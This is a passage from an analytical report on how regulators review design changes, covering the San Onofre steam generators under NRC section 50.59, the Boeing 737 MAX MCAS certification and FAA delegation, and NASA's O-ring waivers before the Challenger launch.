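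Mitsubishi had also made a calculation error. Its flow model, FIT-III, used the wrong definition of the gap between tubes and so underestimated the flow speed. A second program, run after the failure, gave higher speeds and more steam. Mitsubishi maintained that the design would still have passed the industry's vibration test with the correct figures, because the test covered only sideways movement. In December 2013 the NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the flow and vibration design of the Unit 3 generators.

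### What Edison screened and evaluated

The main source on the paperwork is *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), in which the NRC's Office of the Inspector General examined whether the replacement had needed a licence amendment and whether a licence review could have found the problem.

Edison's screening document listed the differences between the old and new generators and identified three matters that needed evaluation, all of them methods of calculation. Edison therefore marked the rule's first seven criteria, which deal with physical changes, as not applicable. It answered no to the eighth and last, which deals with methods. In the evaluation, Edison did not consider whether 377 extra tubes and a new way of holding them made a malfunction more likely.

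At the Inspector General's request, two NRC branch chiefs with expertise in section 50.59 read the package. They found that Edison had reanalysed parts of the design to show that it still met its safety requirements. Under the NEI handbook, a change that needs such a reanalysis counts as having an adverse effect and must go to full evaluation. They also found confident but unsupported claims, such as that the new materials were "a vast improvement". One criticism was that the document was large and complicated but "lacks substance" once taken apart. Another was that the NRC did not allot enough inspection hours to check such a document properly.

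One of the three methods caused a long argument. Edison had replaced ANSYS, a computer program for stress calculations, with another called ABAQUS. Edison classed this as a change to one element of an existing method and reported that sample results from the two programs were within 1 per cent of each other. The NRC specialist who reviewed the package in 2012 considered ABAQUS a different method, which needed NRC approval for the intended application.

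The follow-up inspectors agreed that the method was different but closed the issue because the NRC had accepted ABAQUS for "similar applications" elsewhere. Their best precedent was a study for the Comanche Peak plant of how pipes respond to a rupture. They cited Edison for a minor record-keeping violation. The engineer who wrote up the decision told the Inspector General that "tubes are tubes and metal is metal", then conceded that his inspection plan was "probably flawed" because nobody had looked for approval of the intended use. But the acting head of the NRC's reactor office was inclined to accept Edison's classification.

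None of this concerned the flow modelling, which was the calculation that had gone wrong. An inspector on the special team found that the plant's safety analysis report did not describe how the original generators had been modelled. Edison could not depart from a method that the report did not contain, so the eighth criterion, the only one Edison had judged relevant, did not apply to the FIT-III model.

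The baseline had other faults. According to a former deputy head of the NRC's regional office, Edison had made many changes to the old generators over 25 years without recording them in the safety analysis report. The NRC Office of the Inspector General compared the updated report with the screening document and found at least 14 changes of method that Edison had not listed. NRC staff could not determine whether those changes had needed evaluation, partly because the rule does not require licensees to keep screening records.

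### What the NRC saw before installation

The NRC did look at the steam generator package for Unit 2 just before installation began, during a routine inspection held every three years. A three-person team visited San Onofre from 24 August to 4 September 2009 and sampled 35 items, including the package. The leader and one member had qualified as inspectors about 14 months earlier, and the third was still in training.

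The inspector assigned to the package had joined the NRC straight from college and was on about his second inspection of this kind. He recalled spending two or three days reading the package line by line and asking Edison's engineers for supporting calculations. The team reported no significant findings. A later NRC report on the replacement project relied partly on that result, and in later inspections at Unit 3 the NRC did not select that unit's steam generators for the same review.

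Inspectors can hardly avoid sampling, since a typical reactor goes through about 475 screenings and five evaluations a year. But the sample included the most important change at the plant, and the inspection still missed the gaps that two more experienced reviewers later found in the same document. One of them told the Inspector General that he would have called the documentation inadequate in 2009, perhaps early enough for Edison to correct it before installation.

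A former head of the regional office said that inspectors check a licensee's stated design objectives, "and if they say the right things, it will pass". If what the licensee wrote is wrong, the plant gets equipment that does not work.

### Whether the rule shaped the design

Mitsubishi's report contains some of the best available evidence that a review threshold can influence the designs engineers propose. Edison had stated in its design specification that it intended to justify the new generators under section 50.59. Mitsubishi wrote that this "imposed physical and other constraints on the characteristics of the [replacement steam generator] design".

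A joint Edison and Mitsubishi team knew during design that the void fraction would be higher than in earlier generators. The team considered several ways to lower it, including widening the channel for returning water, enlarging the flow openings in the tube support plates, and removing one of those plates. Mitsubishi wrote that "each of the considered changes had unacceptable consequences" and that the team agreed not to make them. One of the difficulties it listed was that the changes "could impede the ability to justify the RSG design" under section 50.59.

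Friends of the Earth (2013), which campaigned against the plant, took this to confirm that Edison had known of the problems and rejected changes partly to avoid a licence amendment. The Los Angeles Times' *Officials rejected some changes to crippled San Onofre generators* (2013) likewise reported that the need for further approvals was part of the reason. The passages support this account of why changes were rejected, but they do not show that Edison knew the generators would fail, which both companies denied.

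Southern California Edison replied that Mitsubishi had advised it during the design phase that the expected void fraction was acceptable and that no further design changes were necessary. Pete Dietrich, Edison's chief nuclear officer, said the company "would never, and did not," install generators that it believed would affect public safety or impair reliability. This answers the charge of knowing recklessness, but section 50.59 could still have been a reason not to make a change that seemed optional at the time.

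It is less certain how much the rule mattered. Mitsubishi did not rank the difficulties, and the published report does not specify the others. The company told the Los Angeles Times (2013) that the rejected changes would not have made a major difference, and in its report it doubted that any feasible change would have lowered the void fraction enough to prevent the wear. Mitsubishi had reason to say so, since a design that nobody could have fixed reflects less badly on its designer. Still, it attributed the wear mainly to weak contact force, which these changes would not have altered.

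It seems that the threshold was one of several reasons the team left the void fraction high, and that a flawed calculation made this look harmless. Section 50.59 bases the need for a licence amendment on how a new design departs from the old one, so an improvement that departs further can require an amendment that a more familiar design avoids. The team would presumably have accepted an amendment if the model had shown a serious problem, but the model showed an acceptable result, so the team had little reason to do so.

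### Whether a full review would have found the flaw

NRC managers gave the NRC Office of the Inspector General conflicting answers. The former regional head said that a licence review does not validate a design but would have prompted good questions. He said that Edison's acceptance criterion for void fraction was 95 per cent and no other plant was above 90, so a reviewer would have wanted to know why. In hindsight, he called the generators "basically unlicensable". His former deputy agreed that the NRC would not have approved them.

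The acting head of the reactor office and a later deputy head of the regional office both doubted that a review would have caught the problem. The deputy pointed out that NRC reviewers may accept the output of a licensee's model and would not find a mistake in its inputs.

A reviewer could have noticed something odd without finding that mistake, because even FIT-III's figures showed more steam than in Mitsubishi's earlier designs. But Edison could have answered that the design passed the industry's vibration test with room to spare. To get further, the reviewer would have had to ask about vibration within the plane of the U, which no nuclear steam generator of this type was known to have suffered. Researchers were studying related behaviour, however. The timeline in Mitsubishi's report includes a journal paper from February 2006, during the design work, on instability in tubes that bend mainly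 in the direction of the flow.

A full review would therefore probably have raised a useful question, but it would have been much less likely to reach the right answer. Planning for that review from the start might have helped more, because Edison's design team would then have had no reason to reject a change on the grounds that it might require a licence amendment.

### Disagreement within the NRC, and what followed

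The NRC's staff never settled whether the replacement had needed a licence amendment. The leader of the special inspection thought it had not, based on what his team had sampled. The former deputy regional head thought it had, because the design met one criterion for requiring an amendment: a more than minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. Some of his colleagues accepted this but did not want to penalise Edison for something it could not have known. The acting head of the reactor office said that too much information was missing to decide. By 2014 the plant was being decommissioned, and a senior regional manager saw no compelling reason to spend more inspection time on the question.

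The disagreement over what Edison could have known shows a weakness in self-assessment. If the regulator judges a licensee's answers only by what the licensee knew, a licensee that checks its supplier's work less thoroughly can be faulted for less. The NRC partly avoided this problem by citing Edison for poor design control, which treated the failure to check as a violation in itself.

The NRC had already revised its inspection procedure in March 2013 to clarify terms and improve the selection of samples. A year later its executive director ordered a wider review, including whether section 50.59 was still adequate for replacing major components. The NRC (2015) reported that the review covered eight topics and discussed 17 actions. Its subjects included how to better ensure compliance with section 50.59 and identify design problems earlier. The former regional head had wanted the NRC to go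 further and consider requiring a licence amendment for major components of the reactor's cooling system, which the rule still does not require.

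## The Boeing 737 MAX and airworthiness approval of design changes

At San Onofre, the plant's owner itself decided that the regulator did not need to approve the new steam generators. US aviation rules are stricter on paper, because any change to the design of a certified airliner needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or from someone acting for it. But the manufacturer classifies its own changes, and many of the people acting for the FAA are the manufacturer's employees. Under this system, Boeing greatly strengthened one function of its 737 MAX while key FAA officials still believed the function was minor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

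### Type certificates and the changed product rule

An airliner's *type certificate* records the FAA's finding that the design meets the airworthiness standards. The approved design is the baseline for later changes, which eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* divides into minor and major. Under section 21.93, a change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The manufacturer can make a minor change under a method the FAA has accepted, before submitting any data to the agency. For a major change, it must supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the standards, and certify that they do. The rule does not define "appreciable", and the FAA says the certificate holder must determine whether a change is major or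 minor.

Airworthiness standards grow stricter over the decades, and section 21.101, the *changed product rule*, determines which edition applies to a modified aircraft. The default is the edition in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change. The manufacturer may use an older edition if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the area in question, or if meeting the newer standard would be impractical or add little to safety. The FAA must also consider earlier changes to the same design when judging significance. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or invalidates the assumptions behind its certification. A change so extensive that it calls for a substantially complete new investigation needs a new type certificate under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*.

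FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) explains that the agency adopted this rule because manufacturers were producing fewer new designs and repeatedly changing old ones. At first, an applicant had to show that the "changed product" met the standards. In 2012 the agency replaced those words with "change and areas affected by the change". FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) says the new wording matched what the agency had always intended and done. The narrower wording keeps reviews manageable, but it makes them depend heavily on how widely the manufacturer draws the affected areas.

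The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Some of the standards it had to meet dated from 1967, some from Boeing's application in 2012, and others from the years between. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a central warning system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Boeing argued that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted an exception. Such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

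### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

*Delegation* means that a regulator lets a company's own staff make approval findings on the regulator's behalf. Boeing holds an Organization Designation Authorization, under which selected employees decide whether parts of a design meet FAA standards. Boeing pays them, but in this role they are supposed to represent the FAA. A nuclear licensee applying section 50.59 also judges its own changes, but in its own name.

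There is a good practical case for delegation. The engineers who design a flight-control computer usually understand it better than anyone else, and no regulator could employ enough specialists to repeat all their work. World of Aviation reported that the FAA's Boeing oversight office had just 47 employees, who had to supervise Boeing's delegates and certify some parts of each aircraft themselves. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that most aviation authorities delegate. The safety record under this system had been excellent. The team's chairman noted that US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years.

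### A function that Boeing preferred not to call new

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320. It believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it fitted larger engines to the 737. These made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It used a sensor on the fuselage that measures the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make, and let it move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees.

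Boeing told the FAA about MCAS early but gave it little prominence. At a technical briefing in May 2012, it appeared in only two lines of text across 482 slides, according to Insurance Journal (2020). According to minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting, which the House committee obtained, if staff emphasised MCAS as a new function "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Staff planned to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed. The committee found no evidence that this employee told the agency about the plan.

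The description was defensible, since MCAS did build on the speed trim system, but it affected how closely the FAA examined MCAS. According to a government audit reported by The Columbian, the agency relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and Boeing had not identified MCAS as one. AIN (2020) reported that the FAA concentrated on areas it considered high-risk, such as the engines, the landing gear and the new electronic control of the spoilers.

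Boeing already had evidence that MCAS needed closer review. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he called the result "catastrophic". At least four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this, but the House committee found no sign that any of them told the agency.

Boeing had a large commercial interest in limiting the MAX's "training impact". Airlines that already flew the 737 wanted their pilots to move to the MAX after a short computer course, which the FAA calls Level B training, with no simulator time. In a 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The goal also affected the design. In 2013, an engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading that pilots could use to check the measured one. Managers rejected it,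 partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to a simulator requirement. The Los Angeles Times article *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) cites unnamed sources who said that Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, wanted simulator training for its pilots but Boeing dissuaded it.

### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing found that the MAX also fell short of the FAA's standards for behaviour near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 the programme's general manager and its chief project engineer approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and raised the maximum stabiliser movement from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The larger movement was defensible in itself because a stabiliser has less effect at low speed, but MCAS could now act in ordinary flight soon after take-off. The low-speed version also no longer required the aircraft to be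 turning hard, so one faulty sensor could set it off. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

Boeing's severity rating for an MCAS malfunction determined whether the system could rely on a single sensor. FAA guidance allows a failure with "major" effects about once in 100,000 flight hours, one with "hazardous" effects once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion, and no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would promptly trim against it. If Boeing had instead rated it catastrophic, the word its own test pilot used, the standards would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor.

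The redesign should have prompted Boeing to test that assumption again. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to reflect the MCAS changes and had updated its safety and hazard assessments inconsistently. Nobody evaluated the possible effects on the flight deck or identified the extra work a malfunction could create for the crew. Boeing did not adequately review the design assumptions either.

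In 2015 one of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 one of these employees raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope with repeated activation. According to the House committee, colleagues dismissed some of these concerns and did not investigate others thoroughly. Boeing did not report them to the FAA, and no regulation specifically required it to. When the chief project engineer approved the design, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

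The redesign was also easy to miss because Boeing made it before the MAX was certified, as a revision to a pending application rather than a separate change to an approved design. A large certification programme can last five years, and engineers revise the aircraft throughout. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA consider adding steps to put such revisions through the safety and human-factors assessments again.

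The FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. But Boeing submitted no documents detailing the change, the Los Angeles Times reported. FAA certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the Department of Transportation's inspector general that they had not known about the change, according to Courthouse News.

### How MCAS came out of the pilots' manual

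On 30 March 2016, hours after the two managers approved the redesign, Boeing's Mark Forkner asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. Forkner was the 737's chief technical pilot and dealt with the FAA on training. The officials who agreed to his request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The request would have been reasonable if MCAS had still operated only in extreme manoeuvres at high speed, since a manual that describes every background function is harder to use.

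The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the redesign, and Forkner may not have known about the redesign at the time. In November 2016, after MCAS behaved unexpectedly in a simulator, he told a colleague in a chat message that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Yet in January 2017 he again asked the FAA to leave MCAS out, saying it operated far outside normal flight.

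The FAA officials could not have told from the first request alone whether the person making it believed it, because the argument would have been the same either way. They needed to compare the request with the current design, but they relied on Boeing's account of MCAS, and nothing required anyone to reopen their decision when that account became out of date. The FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of MCAS, so it could not judge whether pilots needed to learn about it. The FAA approved the Level B training that Boeing had proposed.

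The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found a gap in the control of manuals. Regulations require an airliner's operating procedures to be in its Airplane Flight Manual, which the FAA approves. But FAA guidance let Boeing put most of them in the crew operations manual, where it could change them without FAA approval.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty angle-of-attack sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised that the stabiliser was moving by itself and told the crew how to cut its electric power. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading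 triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

After the grounding, the FAA identified faults in the 737 MAX's design, though poor maintenance also contributed to the Lion Air crash and some commentators blamed the pilots. FAA (2022) lists MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its authority as separate safety issues. Boeing's own staff had raised the first two before certification. The revised software compares two sensors and activates only once per event, and the FAA now requires simulator training. Boeing had tried for years to avoid that requirement, and the crashes cost it far more than the discount it would have owed Southwest if the training had been required from the start.

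### Whether Boeing and the FAA followed the process

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. The team thought the rule addressed separate changes well, but not their cumulative effect, interactions between systems or pilots' responses. The documents submitted to the FAA never evaluated MCAS as one complete function, and they were so long and fragmented that reviewers struggled to assess whether MCAS complied. The team recommended that the FAA evaluate every change in relation to the whole aircraft and its crew, which would reverse the emphasis of the 2012 wording.

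The House committee was much harsher, accusing Boeing of concealing crucial information and attributing the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. Committee Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. In an earlier statement carried by AJOT, two senior Republicans said the FAA followed its process but based decisions on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. The Department of Transportation's inspector general also found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process.

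These accounts are compatible on the main point. The House committee itself argued that if an aircraft can comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules must be flawed. Boeing could avoid scrutiny of MCAS without breaking the changed product rule, because the rule relied on Boeing to identify what was important.

It is harder to say how much delegation was to blame. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. On the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, and some of the agency's engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the programme. Delegates' independence is also easily compromised when the company controls their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the Boeing delegates who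 responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show how often this pressure altered a finding.

Decisions made inside the FAA can also come under pressure. In late 2018 Boeing stopped putting copper foil on part of the 787's wings, where the foil helped prevent lightning from igniting the fuel. It had built about 40 sets of wings this way before it obtained approval. On 22 February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on the advice of its specialists. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision. One FAA official told the House committee's staff that Boeing had gamed the system by building first, since it could then point to its delivery schedule and the cost of scrapping the wings. An associate administrator replied that Boeing could build what it liked at its own financial risk,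 as long as it delivered nothing unapproved. The NRC takes the same position when nuclear plants install equipment before it has ruled on the equipment's use.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that manufacturers have a safety function that is independent of the design organisation and has the authority to influence the design. NASA and the US Navy have gone further by giving some technical decisions to engineers who are not responsible for cost or schedule.

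### The criminal cases

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and prosecutors deferred the case. They charged only one individual, Forkner, whose lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. A jury in Texas acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. The verdict did not settle what he knew at each stage, and it did not close the gap in the approval process.

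In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the terms that December. The department then dropped its demand for a guilty plea and settled with Boeing for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The judge criticised the settlement but dismissed the charge in November 2025. No court has convicted anyone over the crashes.

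### What Congress changed, and what Boeing may do now

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires airliner manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, along with the relevant safety assessments. The FAA cannot delegate a finding on a critical design feature until it has itself checked the assumptions about how people will respond. It must also approve the individuals a company chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and a manager who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty.

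These provisions address specific failures on the MAX. A manufacturer can no longer lawfully disclose a function like MCAS only in two lines of a slide deck. The act does less to prevent poor judgement, because someone at the company still has to recognise that a revision matters and tell the right official. Manufacturers can also influence tests. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that, while the FAA was recertifying the MAX, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

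From December 2022, the act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. Boeing had a fair argument that pilots who switch between versions are safer if the cockpits match, but it could make that argument only because the FAA had granted the earlier exception.

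The FAA also has not fully fixed the changed product rule. In June 2026, a recommendation to update the rule for new technology and exceptions was still open, according to the inspector general. The text in force in August 2026 still limits the manufacturer's task to the change and the areas it affects.

Boeing is still authorised to act for the FAA, which renewed the authorisation for three years from June 2025. The FAA had also taken over from Boeing the issuing of airworthiness certificates for each newly built MAX in 2019 and each newly built 787 in 2022. It began returning part of this work in September 2025, when it let Boeing and FAA inspectors issue the certificates in alternate weeks. Sharing the work gives FAA inspectors more time on the factory floor, and the weeks when they issue the certificates give them a direct check on what Boeing's staff are passing.

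### The door plug, 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Nobody died, and the seat beside the plug was empty. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found in 2025 that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing.

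The plug's design was sound, and nobody had proposed changing it. In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that a contractor could repair damaged rivets nearby. Boeing's procedures required a record whenever anyone removed such a part, but nobody created one. From that record, the next team would have known to refit the bolts and an inspector would have known to check them. Instead, other workers closed the plug without the bolts, and the aircraft left the factory with the fault undocumented. Only one member of the factory's specialist door team had opened a plug before, and that person was on leave.

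The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and supervision its workers needed to follow the procedure consistently. It also faulted the FAA for not making Boeing correct repeated lapses in the same procedure. Even if the FAA had taken back every delegated design approval, it could still have missed those four bolts, because Boeing's inspection depended on a record that the workers had to create.

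## NASA's waivers and the Navy's separate technical authority

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended against launching in the cold. NASA managers disputed their reasoning in a teleconference, and by about 11 p.m. Thiokol's managers had reversed the recommendation. A presidential commission under William Rogers later questioned most of the main participants, so its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) documents the dispute and the reversal almost minute by minute.

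### A seal that hot gas was never meant to reach

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each field joint, where crews connected the cases at the launch site, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat. The second ring was a backup for the first. In a 1977 pressure test, Thiokol found that the joint opened slightly, although its analysis had predicted that the joint would close. This opening could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable and recommended a redesign. They repeated their objections in memos in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply to either.

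Shuttle rules required most flight systems to survive at least one failure. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the pressure in the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum. It reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the vehicle. The joint no longer met the rule, so NASA needed a *waiver*, formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. A headquarters official, Michael Weeks, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next flight. NASA processed the waiver outside the board that normally controlled changes to requirements, although its representatives signed it. Two officials told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

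The new classification did little to change what managers believed. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle programme at the time, still assumed both seals would work unless the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Neither the waiver nor the list of critical parts included that qualification. Some Marshall and Thiokol documents still described the joint as having a backup long after 1982.

### How the acceptable damage grew

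After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. More damage followed in February 1984. Thiokol justified flying again with a calculation that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, a margin of about 5 per cent.

A test meant to check the seals also increased the damage to them. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to look for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure. The stronger flow blew holes in the putty, and these holes later focused hot gas on the ring. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent and then 88 per cent as the test pressure went up. Thiokol and NASA knew about the connection and accepted it because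 they wanted to be sure each ring could seal.

In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch until then, and soot got past the first ring in two field joints. Thiokol called this "not desirable" but "acceptable". After a flight that April, Thiokol's engineers found that the first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum.

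Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, responded by imposing a *launch constraint*, which under Marshall's definition meant that the problem blocked every launch until engineers had fixed it or had good reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy then waived the constraint himself for the six flights before Challenger's. He told the Rogers Commission that the constraint obliged him to show at each readiness review that the damage stayed within past experience. He applied it only to the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the erosion calculation had failed for the nozzle, the similar one for the field joint was suspect too. Mulloy answered that a weak leak test had let a defective ring through and that later tests used a higher pressure.

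NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme manager, but the managers above Marshall apparently did not know about this one. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, was asked why and said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had refused, but that staff had mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, and that this was why nobody raised it at Challenger's readiness review. The mistake can hardly be the whole explanation, because the closure entry is dated 23 January, eight days after the top-level review.

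### The teleconference of 27 January

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard this in the afternoon, and at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time they joined a call with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, explained that cold rubber is harder and moves into a gap more slowly. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In Thiokol's tests the previous year, a rubber ring at 100°F had kept contact with a metal surface as the surface moved away. At 75°F the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

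Timing mattered because the joint opened as pressure built up. Thiokol expected the second ring to seal if gas reached it within 170 milliseconds of ignition, but saw only a slight chance that it would seal after 330 milliseconds. If the cold slowed the first ring, gas might get past it too late for the second ring to seal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown.

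NASA's managers objected. Mulloy argued that the second ring would be in position even if the first was slow, and that rings had sealed in two tests at 30°F. He also pointed out that after 24 flights without a launch rule on joint temperature, Thiokol was in effect proposing one the night before a launch. He acknowledged he may have said that such a rule could delay the launch until April. George Hardy, deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

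These arguments had some merit but were weaker than they sounded. The 30°F tests used a ring in a test device, not in a real joint. The claim about the second ring depended on the first ring moving at its usual speed, which the engineers doubted. Someone on the call also pointed out that soot had got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage.

The participants could have tested that last point with data they already had. They compared only the flights with damaged field joints, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage, compared with all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The stronger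 leak test does not explain this difference. Among the 15 flights after NASA adopted it for all the field joints, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the other 11.

Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the caucus lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, tried again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, later said that one important point had become clear in the caucus: rings with cuts 0.125 inches deep had still sealed in tests. This was true, but according to Mulloy those tests took place at ordinary temperatures. Like the two sound calculations at Flixborough, the result did not answer the main question, which here was whether the rings would seal in the cold.

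Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching and that nobody had polled him. When the call resumed, Kilminster described the temperature data as inconclusive and read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

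Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz off the line. He said NASA should not fly the motor below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which it was supposedly qualified. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald considered this reading absurd, because such a large mass of fuel would stay warm for hours in extreme cold while the joints froze. The specification could be read either way, and the managers used the reading that allowed the launch.

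At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later said that the issue had been resolved at his level and that no launch rule required a waiver. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

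### The reversed burden of proof, and two explanations

Lund told the Commission that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its motors were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and he noticed the reversal only days later.

The reversal mattered because nobody had good data. The coldest previous flight had been at 53°F, and the forecast was nearly 30 degrees lower. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not. The lack of data would have been a reason to wait in an ordinary review, but it counted against the engineers once they had to prove danger, and Thiokol could call the evidence inconclusive and recommend a launch. The risk of disaster could be real even if most of the seals worked. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, observed that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail,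 since five of them held the next morning.

Why experienced people accepted this reversal is still debated. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident. Vaughan described a gradual acceptance of deviation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Each time a ring came back damaged from a successful flight, managers and engineers treated the damage as tolerable and judged the next flight against that level of damage. Hardy's testimony fits this account, since he thought the teleconference resembled many earlier discussions of flight readiness.

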